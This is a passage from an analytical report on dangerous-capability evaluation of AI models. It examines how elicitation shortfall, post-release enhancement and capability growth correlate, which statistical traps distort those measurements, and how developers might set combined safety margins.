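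Not every enhancement favours large models. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was worth a factor of about 10. The method needs a teacher better than the student, so it can't improve the best model. But when the best model improves, weaker models have a better teacher.

### A forecast and its uncertainties

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to express these gains as a yearly rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024). They were working on risk assessment for SaferAI and wanted to know how much more capable a model with public or stolen weights would become as people kept enhancing it.

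They pictured a grid with a column for each year's models and a row for each year's enhancements. Each column would show how newer enhancements affect the same models, and each row how the same enhancements affect different years' models. A full grid would help considerably to distinguish absorption from complementarity. A technique that helps each new model less than the one before suggests absorption, and one that helps each new model more suggests complementarity.

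They lacked the data to fill in the grid, so they combined published gains using their own guesses about how well techniques work together. Within a category, they raised each new technique's gain to a power between 0 and 1 and multiplied the existing gain by the result. For example, they gave chain-of-thought prompting a gain of 3 and a power of 0.5, so the existing gain from prompting rose from 26 to 45 (26 × √3). To combine the five categories, they counted the largest total in full, raised the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.36, and so on.

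By late 2023, the totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for ways of choosing among several solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Multiplying them would give a gain of about 860 million. The formula gives about 45,000 with its constant at 0.6, but would give about 1,200 at 0.3 and 2.4 million at 0.8. Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on how enhancements combine, and Lifland and colleagues had almost no data on that.

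They estimated the trend at a factor of 10 a year. Constants from 0.3 to 0.8 gave factors of about 4 to 40 a year (0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude). They cautioned against taking the number too seriously, since many of the inputs were quick guesses about an ill-defined "average task". Newer enhancements also tended to use more computation, which inflated the trend, though the researchers thought the enhancements they had missed might roughly offset this.

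Davidson and colleagues were surprised to find that the simple ReAct loop still added to the gain from LATS, a scaffold that searches through many possible sequences of actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they estimated a gain of about 4 for ReAct and 400 for LATS. The combined gain was about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the two. They had assumed that LATS made ReAct redundant, and had suspected that enhancements for the same task would have diminishing returns. The result rests on a rough extrapolation from two models.

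It is hard to say whether stronger models gain more from enhancement, partly because the answer depends on how the gain is measured. In figures that Lifland and colleagues collected, LATS raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 48.1% to 86.9%, and GPT-4's from an average of about 79% to 94.4%. The weaker model gained 39 points and the stronger one 15, but LATS removed about three-quarters of the errors in both cases.

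The gains from enhancing a single model must run out eventually. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They also expected this limit to be hard to observe, because researchers keep moving on to enhancements that suit larger models. The yearly gain across the field could therefore stay steady even while the gains for every individual model shrink.

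Lifland revisited these rates in May 2025, in rough notes titled *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, and gave the tenfold figure very little weight. A comparison of successive Qwen generations with similar training compute suggested that algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of about 4 a year, with individual estimates from about 1 to 10. This measures growth between models, so it does not replace the 2024 forecast, which concerned a fixed model with later add-ons.

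The notes also consider whether advances help more at larger scales. The standard example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, whose advantage grew with the amount of compute used. Lifland raised an overall estimate of algorithmic progress from 4 to about 6.3 a year to account for such cases, but was highly uncertain about the size of the adjustment. If advances work this way, a common shock would help a large new model more than a small old one. Enhancement and growth would still rise together, but a developer who judged the shock by its effect on the old model would underestimate its effect on the new one.

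### When developers do the enhancing

Developers' own post-training, the training that follows a model's long initial run on general text, now produces much of the improvement that once came from add-ons. In an early case measured by METR (2024), OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised the scores of agents built on it by 26 percentage points on a set of moderately easy tasks, about as much as the step up from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own additions, such as better prompts and tools, had a smaller effect. The 26 points count as capability growth if they appear in later versions of GPT-4, even though OpenAI did not repeat the initial training.

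According to Epoch AI, until about 2024 developers typically used 100 times as much compute for the initial training run as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial compute, though Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. In its illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training could now manage with $20 million and $2 million, which makes post-training a larger share of the total. This saving would explain why GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

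The border between enhancement and growth can blur as spending on post-training changes. Lifland and colleagues counted a technique as an enhancement if it cost at most 10% of the original training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training is 1% of the larger initial run but 10% of the smaller one, exactly at the limit. If the developer tripled its post-training on the smaller run, the same kind of work would count as growth. Anyone studying the correlation over time would have to fix the border in advance, or new techniques would change category partway through the data.

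The shift may also be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of the initial run's compute would match it in eight months. After that, each further increase would require a much larger total budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that this pace could not last much more than a year. A correlation estimated from the years when post-training was cheap to expand may therefore not hold in later years.

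Epoch AI argues that OpenAI did not apply the new methods at full scale to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because the experiments would have taken too much time and compute. If so, GPT-4.5 may have had considerable capability that nobody elicited.

### The argument about unused capability

Some people who work on AI safety believe that a lot of unused capability has built up because companies start work on the next model before they know what the current one can do. Users found most of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, for example. If each generation leaves more unexplored, fast growth adds to the capability that later enhancements can bring out, so enhancement and capability growth should rise together. Sceptics reply that developers' training has already brought out what was easy to reach. On this view, when a current model fails to fix a difficult bug, it usually lacks the ability,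 and no scaffold could supply it.

Commercial coding scaffolds offer a partial test because companies have put a great deal of work into them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two of them with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds on long, mostly software-related tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in both Anthropic's Claude Code and METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 ran in both OpenAI's Codex and METR's Triframe scaffold, in which copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step.

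Neither commercial scaffold gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR suspected that Claude Code might need more tokens and raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the result barely changed. Earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either.

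METR gives some reasons why the commercial scaffolds might do better elsewhere. Their makers designed them for people who check in on the work, while in METR's tasks the model works without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, even though no user was there to reply. METR's versions of the scaffolds were also imperfect, and a model trained specifically for Codex might have used it better than GPT-5 did.

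The result is evidence against a lot of unused capability that today's scaffolds could easily reach. It is weaker evidence about what next year's scaffolds might do, because METR compared scaffolds that all existed at the same time. It also isn't clear evidence of absorption, which would make scaffolds help less over time, because METR found little benefit from the commercial ones even for the oldest model it tried, in April 2025.

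Other comparisons find larger effects, depending on the task and on what they measure. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that, for a given model, changing the harness moved pass rates by at most 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. These harnesses score nearly the same when the token budget is generous, but under a tight budget the less efficient ones would run out of tokens and score lower. On ARC-AGI-3, where the harness determines what a model can remember between moves, the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points.

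Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models with more than one scaffold on the same benchmarks. On a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made all the models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others, much as Starace found. In the most extreme cases, a better scaffold achieved the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost, which Gundlach and colleagues equate to about two years of ordinary price declines.

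They suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would make scaffolds and capability complements, but they say their data can't show this. They also have too few results over time to tell whether scaffolds are improving. Their most suggestive finding is that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. One possible explanation is that Anthropic trains Claude inside that scaffold and adapts the scaffold to Claude. If so, the developer's scaffold and model would improve together, while outsiders' scaffolds might help each new model less or even make it perform worse. Whether the correlation was positive or negative would then depend on whose scaffolds a researcher counted.

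The claim about unused capability is hard to settle because few people keep working on an old model. Scher points out that one could test it by putting a lot of effort into improving a single model with many methods, but a better or cheaper model typically replaces a flagship within a few months. Fast capability growth therefore reduces observed enhancement, which can make the correlation look negative even if old models have plenty of unused capability. A developer whose old models seem to gain little after release should check whether anyone was still trying to improve them. Someone who has stolen a model's weights and can't get its successor has a reason to keep improving it.

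## How measurement can create or hide a correlation

If nobody keeps working on old models, post-release enhancement and capability growth can look negatively correlated when they are not. Random noise in test scores can also create a false correlation, even when evaluators give every model the same attention. This happens because each of the three quantities is a difference between two scores, and some scores appear in two of the differences.

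### Scores that count twice

Suppose an evaluator has four scores for each model. M is its score on the quick test at release, T its score on a thorough test at release, L its score a year later with new enhancements, and N its successor's score on the quick test. The evaluator then calculates

Shortfall = T − M

Enhancement = L − T

Growth = N − M

If T is three points too high by chance, the measured shortfall is three points too large and the measured enhancement is three points too small. If M is three points too low by chance, measured shortfall and growth are both three points too large.

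To find the size of this effect, suppose the models don't really differ, so their scores vary only because of noise. Let t, m, l and n be the noise in the four scores, each independent of the others and with variance v. Each difference contains two of them, so its variance is 2v. The covariance of shortfall and enhancement is the average of

(t − m)(l − t) = tl − t² − ml + mt

The product of two independent noises averages zero, which leaves only −t², with an average of −v. Dividing by 2v gives a correlation of −0.5. For shortfall and growth,

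(t − m)(n − m) = tn − tm − mn + m²

Here only m² remains, so the correlation is +0.5. Enhancement and growth have no score in common, and their correlation is zero.

In the Heron example, growth was S − L, where S and L are the successor's and the old model's scores with the newest scaffolds. Under this definition, noise affects different pairs.

| How the evaluator measures growth | Shortfall and enhancement | Shortfall and growth | Enhancement and growth |
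|---|---|---|---|
| N − M, quick tests | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| S − L, newest scaffolds | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Medical researchers call this problem mathematical coupling. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs found that patients with the highest initial pressure improved most, which suggested that the drugs worked better for them. The pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis. A similar error could support the conjecture that better models leave less to elicit. If a researcher correlates M with T − M, noise alone gives a correlation of −0.71.

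Real data contain both noise and true differences. If the true shortfall and the true enhancement have the same variance, their measured correlation is a weighted average of the true correlation and −0.5. The weight on the true correlation is the reliability, which is the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences. Suppose the true values of each quantity have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3. The measured variance of each quantity is 36 + 9 + 9 = 54, so the reliability is two-thirds. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.17, and a true correlation of zero as −0.17.

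Noise of 3 points is realistic for a small benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, with standard deviations above 1.5 points. On a set of 71 tasks, the same noise per task would give a standard deviation of about 4 points.

As with the thorough test, the evaluator can fix this by running the quick test separately for each difference. *Assessing baseline dependency of anchor-based minimal important change (MIC)* recommends the same for clinical scores. Averaging two quick-test results and using the average in both differences is less effective. For example, it reduces the false correlation between shortfall and growth only from 0.5 to 0.33.

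Repeating a test doesn't remove an error that occurs in every run. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most reported scores for the models before this training that were well below the official ones, which made the gains from training hard to judge. If an evaluator tests a model with a faulty prompt, M is too low every time. The shortfall is real, because the test missed some of the model's ability. But if the evaluator fixes the prompt before testing the successor, N − M includes the effect of the repair as well as any growth. Measuring growth with the same good setup on both models avoids this.

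### Correcting for the remaining noise

With separate repeats, noise no longer pushes the correlation towards −0.5 or +0.5, but noise still pulls it towards zero. In the example, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.33. The textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is 0.67 here, and recovers 0.5.

The correction can give badly wrong results when researchers have to estimate the reliabilities from little data. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two measures of how hard training images are for a model to learn. In 70 of 100 classes of images, it returned correlations above 1 in absolute value, which are impossible. An estimated reliability can be very close to zero by chance, and dividing by it gives an enormous number. Li and Ni prove that this makes the correction's mean squared error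 infinite, even when the reliabilities are estimated from separate data.

Their alternative corrects a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero. In simulations with a reliability of 0.2, it more than halved the error with 500 units but made no correction 94% of the time with 20 units. A study of AI models will have dozens of units at most, so reducing the noise is better than correcting for it afterwards. Averaging five runs of every test would raise the reliability in the example from 0.67 to 0.91, and the true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.45.

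A benchmark can rank models well and still measure gaps badly. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, their difference has a reliability of only 0.5, because subtracting them cancels most of the real variation but not the noise. This may be one reason the GAIA gaps ranked models so differently on the two levels.

### Points, log-odds and ceilings

The choice of scale can determine which model has the larger shortfall. Suppose thorough testing raises one model's score from 50% to 75% and another's from 90% to 97%. The first model gains 25 percentage points and the second gains 7. On the log-odds scale, which takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, the first gains 1.10 and the second 1.28, so the second model has the larger shortfall.

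The scale can also create a correlation. In the invented example below, thorough testing adds 1 unit of log-odds to every model's score, and later enhancement adds 1 more. The models differ only in their scores on the quick test.

| Quick score | Shortfall, points | Enhancement, points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.2 | 21.9 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 24.4 |
| 30% | 23.8 | 22.2 |
| 40% | 24.4 | 18.7 |
| 60% | 20.3 | 11.4 |
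| 80% | 11.6 | 5.2 |

Every model gains the same amount in log-odds, so there is no variation to correlate. In percentage points, the correlation is 0.48 across all six models, −0.88 among those that start at 20% to 40%, and 0.97 among those that start at 40% to 80%. Two researchers who used the same method on benchmarks of different difficulty could therefore report correlations of opposite sign.

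Log-odds can exaggerate small differences near the ends of the scale. On a test with 100 tasks, going from 97 to 99 correct adds 1.12 units, slightly more than going from 50 to 75, so two lucky answers can look like a large gain. At 0% and 100% the log-odds are infinite. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, preferably the one in which the developer sets its allowances.

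Changing the scale can't recover what a test doesn't record. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, describe a ceiling effect as a test so easy that many people get the maximum score, and a floor effect as the reverse. Floors tend to create positive correlations. Suppose that in half of a group of models, shortfall and enhancement are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of 4. The other half are too weak to solve any task under any condition, so their measured shortfalls and enhancements are all zero. Across the whole group, the correlation between shortfall and enhancement is 0.82.

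Ceilings distort several quantities at once. In this invented case, each model's time horizon is 2 hours on the quick test, and its shortfall, enhancement and growth are all equal. The longest task takes 16 hours, so the evaluator records any longer horizon as 16 hours.

| Model | True horizons in hours: quick test, thorough test, enhanced, successor | True doublings: shortfall, enhancement, growth | Measured doublings |
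|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 2, 8, 32, 128 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| C | 2, 16, 128, 1,024 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 0, 0 |

The true correlation is 1 for every pair. The measured correlation is −0.87 between shortfall and both enhancement and growth, and 0.5 between enhancement and growth. The ceiling makes the most dangerous model appear to have stopped improving.

Such results can also look precise. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* used simulations to show that the measured difference between two groups shrinks to zero, and its confidence interval narrows, as scores pile up at a limit. Statisticians sometimes use a Tobit model, which treats a maximum score as "this high or higher". But *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* concludes that ordinary Tobit models don't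 fix the problem in analyses of change scores, and that multilevel versions do so only under specific assumptions. It recommends choosing a test without a floor or ceiling, which for AI means adding harder tasks before models approach the maximum score.

### What a small sample can show

Suppose a researcher measures shortfall and enhancement without error in six models and finds a correlation of 0.5. The usual confidence interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The sampling error of z is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is 0.549 and the standard deviation is 0.577, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.58 to 1.68. Converting back gives an interval for the correlation of −0.52 to 0.93.

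The same transformation gives the required sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% level, z must be 2.80 standard deviations from zero, so n = 3 + (2.80/z)². A true correlation of 0.5 requires the 29 models mentioned earlier. If noise reduces that correlation to 0.33, about 68 models are needed.

Detecting a correlation is also easier than measuring it precisely. With 29 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73. In the worked example of a combined margin, if all three pairs had the same correlation, a value in that range could require a reserve of anywhere from 21-fold to 62-fold.

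McFadyen and colleagues call their six-model trends in the gain from repeated submissions "descriptive only", and the same caution applies to the gain from splitting a token budget among ten attempts. The strongest trend in that second gain was a Kendall's tau of −0.73 on TerminalBench, where 2 of the 15 pairs of models ran against the trend. Of the 720 possible orders of six models, 20 fit the trend at least as well (1 with no pair out of place, 5 with one and 14 with two). Another 20 fit the opposite trend at least as well, so an exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 40/720, or 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trend had the same direction on all five benchmarks, but these results aren't independent confirmations because they all come from the same six models.

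### Models from the same family

These calculations treat each model as independent evidence, but successive models in a family share training data, code and staff, so they often have the same strengths and weaknesses. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports typical correlations of about 0.78 within version series and 0.90 within checkpoint series, although the correlation for one checkpoint series fell from 0.90 to 0.56 under a different scoring method.

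Models from different companies are not fully independent either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Both studies concern answers to individual questions, so they don't show how similar scaffold gains are within a model family.

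To estimate roughly how many independent models a sample is equivalent to, divide the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ab, where m is the number of models per family and a and b are the shares of the variance in the two quantities that lie between families. Suppose a sample has 30 models in six families of five, and half the variance in each of shortfall and enhancement lies between families. The divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the sample is equivalent to about 15 independent models. The interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 would then run from −0.02 to 0.81.

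Pooling model families can also reverse the sign of a correlation, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three models in one family have shortfalls of 4, 6 and 8 points and enhancements of 8, 6 and 4. Three models in another family have shortfalls of 14, 16 and 18 and enhancements of 18, 16 and 14. Within each family the correlation is −1, but across all six models it is 0.81, because both shortfalls and enhancements are larger in the second family.

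Which correlation matters depends on who sets the margin. An established developer knows how its own model family behaves and can include that in the expected values, so it needs the correlation within families. A regulator assessing a new company's first model doesn't know how that family behaves, so the pooled correlation is closer to what it needs.

Averaging over test settings can hide a reversal in the same way. On a set of science questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt had no solved examples and trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt had two. On average, Qwen2-1.5B led by 6.4 points. In 15 of the 16 such reversals they found across four benchmarks, averaging produced a single winner.

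### Which models get a thorough test

Evaluators usually work hardest on the models that interest them most. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two models in its research on time horizons, with lighter elicitation for the rest. This is a sensible use of staff, but it would bias a study of correlation. When a model gets less effort, its thorough score is too low, so its shortfall looks small. If someone later applies a method that already existed at release, the gain looks like enhancement. Uneven effort therefore lowers the measured correlation between shortfall and enhancement, and repeating each test with the same effort as before doesn't remove the bias. If the models that get more effort also come from the fastest-improving companies, shortfall and growth will look positively correlated.

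Choosing models by their quick scores causes another error. An evaluator who reserves thorough tests for the models with the highest quick scores will often pick models that were lucky. Their M is too high, so both T − M and N − M come out too small. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run but by only 0.0035 over repeated runs, a lead that was not distinguishable from zero.

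Selection can create a correlation even without noise. Suppose shortfall and enhancement are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, but researchers publish results only for models whose total gain is above the median. Among the published models, the correlation is about −0.47, because a model with a small shortfall enters the sample only if its enhancement was large, and one with a small enhancement enters only if its shortfall was large. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

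### A study that could estimate the three correlations

A suitable study could follow 45 models, three from each of 15 families. If half the variance lies between families, this sample provides about as much information as 30 independent models, just enough to detect a true correlation of 0.5 when noise is negligible. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would require nearly 130 models. The researchers would fix the list of families in advance and include every main release, whatever its score. Each family would need four successive releases, so that all three models have a successor. Models with open weights are the safest choice because no company can withdraw them, but many of the most capable models are closed. To include closed models, the researchers would need a promise of continued access.

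The tasks would range from very easy to far too hard for any current model. The researchers would divide them at random into three sets of 70 and use a different set for each quantity. This separates the measurements more than repeating a test would, because if a model happened to have learned the answer to one task, that would affect only one of the differences.

| Task set | Earlier score | Later score | Difference |
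|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quick test at release | Thorough test at release | Shortfall |
| 2 | Thorough test at release | Same model a year later, updated scaffolds | Enhancement |
| 3 | Same model a year later, updated scaffolds | Successor, updated scaffolds | Growth |

For the thorough test, engineers would spend the same number of engineer-days building a scaffold for each model, using only methods that were public on that model's release date. They would then freeze each scaffold by saving its code, prompts and tools. A year later, other engineers would spend the same number of engineer-days building an updated scaffold with newer methods and record when each method became public.

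Rerunning the old model with the frozen scaffold after a year should reproduce the thorough score from release. If it doesn't, the company may have altered the model, or the websites and tools that the tasks depend on may have changed. Running the successor with the frozen scaffold shows whether the updated scaffold helps the successor more than it helps the old model (complementarity) or less (absorption).

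This makes eight tests for each model, six for the differences and two for the checks. With five runs per task, the study would need 126,000 runs. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, they would cost $1.26 million, not counting staff.

The analysis should first remove what a developer could have predicted, because the reserve depends only on the remaining errors. The researchers would predict each quantity from facts known at release, such as the model's family, size and score on a separate public benchmark. They should not use the quick score from the first task set as a predictor, because its noise is already part of the shortfall.

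Researchers could then estimate one correlation between model families and another within them. *Computational Typology* (2025) does this for human languages, using a model with a component for each language family and another for each language. As a check, researchers could average the results within each family, test the correlation between those averages against every possible ordering, and repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) used this approach to study how models debate and found a rank correlation of 0.89 across seven families (p = 0.012). The correlation stayed at or above 0.83 whichever family was left out. But controlling for the models' initial accuracy reduced it to 0.77 and raised the p-value to 0.088, so a strong correlation across seven families can become inconclusive after one adjustment.

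A cheaper version could start now with open-weight models from 2025 and dated copies of public scaffolds. The engineers would already know which methods worked later, so their "thorough test at release" would probably be too good, making the shortfall too large and the enhancement too small. The size of this error would vary between models, pushing the correlation between shortfall and enhancement downwards, so a positive correlation would be more convincing than a negative one.

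## Setting a combined margin when the correlation is uncertain

Nobody has yet run a study like the one described above, so developers have to set their margins without knowing the three correlations. They can choose among at least five rules. Four combine separate allowances, and the fifth derives a joint allowance directly from the record of past models.

| Rule | What it assumes | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
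|---|---|---|---|
| Straight addition | All three errors can be large at once | A high percentile for each error | Usually too large if the errors are independent |
| Root-sum-of-squares | The errors are uncorrelated | A standard deviation for each error | Too small if the errors rise together |
| Correlation matrix with a range | Correlations describe the dependence well enough | Standard deviations and a plausible range for each pair | Misses rare joint extremes |
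| Shared-advance scenario | The developer can foresee the kind of advance that matters | An estimated effect on each source | Has no stated level of confidence |
| Joint allowance | The next model will resemble earlier ones | Scores before release and the best later results | Fails when the pace changes |

### Combining separate allowances

With the standard deviations from the earlier worked example, root-sum-of-squares gives a reserve of 14.6, which fails in 5% of cases if the errors are independent. Straight addition gives a reserve of 94, which fails in 5% of cases if the errors are perfectly correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the reserve of 14.6 fails about 12% of the time. If the errors are independent, the reserve of 94 fails about 0.3% of the time.

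A developer who finds both assumptions implausible can state a range for each correlation. Suppose it puts the correlation between −0.2 and 0.4 for shortfall and enhancement, between 0 and 0.5 for shortfall and growth, and between 0.1 and 0.6 for enhancement and growth. The reserve is then about 14 if all three correlations are at the bottom of their ranges and 43 if all three are at the top. The developer can also use the ranges to see which research would help most. Evidence that lowered the top of the range for enhancement and growth by 0.3 would reduce the largest reserve from 43 to 34, while lowering the top of the range for shortfall and enhancement by the same amount would reduce it only to 37.

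Correlations give little information about rare events, so the developer can also work through a scenario in which one advance raises all three quantities. Suppose a rival laboratory already has a secret method for keeping models on track through very long tasks. The developer's test misses the factor of 2 that the method would add today. Outsiders then build the method into scaffolds, which adds a factor of 4, and the successor's training includes it, which adds a factor of 5. These factors multiply to 40 beyond the expected values, which the developer can treat as the minimum reserve. This approach requires no correlation estimate, but the developer can't say how likely the scenario is, and another advance may have a larger effect.

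### A joint allowance from past models

To set a joint allowance, the developer takes each earlier model's pre-release score and subtracts it from the best result that anyone achieved with that model or its successor before the next assessment. For Heron, the difference is 68 − 30, or 38 tasks. The developer calculates this difference for many models and sets the allowance near the top of the range.

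Each model's total of shortfall plus enhancement already reflects any dependence between the two. Suppose three models had shortfalls of 2, 4 and 6 tasks and enhancements of 3, 5 and 7. If the larger shortfalls came with the larger enhancements, the totals are 5, 9 and 13. If the larger shortfalls came with the smaller enhancements, every total is 9. The developer can see the spread in the recorded totals, so it doesn't need to estimate a correlation to know how much to reserve.

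Each total depends only on the first and last scores, so noise in a shared score can't create a false correlation, and the developer doesn't have to classify borderline gains.

The number of past models limits the confidence level. If the next model is no more likely than any earlier one to have the largest total, the chance that it exceeds the largest of 19 past totals is 1 in 20. Nineteen models are therefore enough for a 95% allowance, whatever the shape of the distribution. With six models the chance is 1 in 7, and a 99% allowance needs 99 models. The record also has to include serious attempts to improve each model, or the totals will be too small.

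The assumption that the next model will resemble earlier ones fails when the pace of capability growth changes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

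Suppose a developer's past totals averaged 10 points, made up of 2 for shortfall, 2 for enhancement and 6 for growth. If growth becomes 1.9 times as fast, the average total rises to 15.4, so the old average is 5.4 points too low. Multiplying the old average by 1.9 gives 19, which is 3.6 points too high. To adjust correctly, the developer must know how much of each total came from growth, so it should record that part separately even if it sets a joint allowance.

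The record is also slow to show a change, because each total is complete only when the interval between assessments ends. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar delay in its own data and may detect an acceleration only after it has happened, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Forecasts could fill the gap, but they can be wrong. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

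### Allowances that depend on the test result

The developer should also enlarge the allowance for a model whose score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, because the test has probably missed some of its ability. For example, suppose the last doubling of the budget let the model solve 4 more tasks, and an attacker could use eight times as many tokens as the test did. That is three more doublings, which at the same rate would add 12 tasks.

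This turns part of an apparent correlation into a prediction. In the invented example below, a developer has records for six earlier models.

| Score at the largest budget | Shortfall, tasks | Later enhancement, tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 3 |
| Level | 4 | 7 |
| Level | 6 | 5 |
| Still rising | 10 | 11 |
| Still rising | 12 | 15 |
| Still rising | 14 | 13 |

Across all six models, the correlation between shortfall and enhancement is 0.93. A developer that ignores the first column expects 8 tasks of shortfall and 9 of enhancement for every model. If it assumes the errors are normally distributed, it needs to add a reserve of about 14 tasks for 95% confidence, which brings its margin for these two sources to about 31 tasks.

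A developer who uses the first column expects 4 and 5 tasks for a model whose score has levelled off, and 12 and 13 for one whose score is still rising. The remaining errors still have a correlation of 0.5, but they are much smaller, so the reserve falls to about 5 tasks. The margin is then 14 tasks (4 + 5 + 5) for the level models and 30 (12 + 13 + 5) for the rising ones. The expected values now account for about 92% of the covariance. The developer keeps nearly the same margin as before for rising models and no longer applies an unnecessarily large one to level models.

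The developer should set such a rule using old models and then check it on new ones, since a rule may fit six models by luck. A score that levels off can also mislead. The older model seems to have got stuck early in The Last Ones, and a better scaffold might have got it further. The developer should therefore reduce an allowance only when the score levels off with several different scaffolds.

### Precedents from insurance and measurement

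Insurers in the EU use a correlation matrix that the law prescribes. Under the Solvency II Directive of 2009, an insurer must hold enough capital to cover its losses over one year with 99.5% confidence. The standard formula starts with separate requirements for five kinds of risk: market, counterparty default, life insurance, health insurance and non-life insurance. It combines them as

Basic requirement = √(sum of ρᵢⱼ × Rᵢ × Rⱼ over all i and j)

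where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are two of the separate requirements and ρᵢⱼ is their correlation, which is 1 when i and j are the same. The directive set the correlation at 0.25 for seven of the ten pairs. It set 0.5 for counterparty default with non-life insurance, and zero for non-life insurance with life and with health. At 0.25, two requirements of €100 million each combine to €158 million, compared with €141 million for root-sum-of-squares and €200 million for straight addition. The insurer then adds a requirement for operational risk, such as fraud or failed systems, with no reduction for diversification. The regime therefore uses a matrix for some risks and straight addition for another. An insurer can also ask its supervisor to approve its own model.

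Using 0.25 for every pair in the AI example would give a reserve of about 26, but nothing about AI models supports choosing 0.25. Insurers measure every risk in money, over the same year and at the same level of confidence, and they have long records of claims and market prices. AI evaluators have no agreed unit and only a few models to compare, and the methods behind those models keep changing. No authority has set a common correlation matrix for AI evaluators to use.

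JCGM's guide to measurement uncertainty gives laboratories three ways to find the covariances in its formula. They can measure two quantities together many times, vary a shared influence such as temperature, or rely on experience and general knowledge. An AI evaluator can repeat a test of one model, but can't release the same model many times to see how post-release enhancement varies. The evaluator could vary some shared influences, such as the token budget, and see how the estimates for several models change together.

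The guide also allows laboratories to treat a covariance as insignificant when they have too little information to evaluate it. That default is dangerous for a safety margin. In the worked example, a developer who followed it would choose 14.6 because nobody had studied the correlations, even though not knowing them is a reason to consider larger reserves.

### What developers' frameworks require

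Anthropic's early policies treated the three sources separately. The *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (September 2023) committed the company to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the level of concern, so that training could continue safely during the tests. To limit elicitation shortfall, it planned to test with techniques close to its best. It counted a model as dangerous if post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training would make it dangerous.

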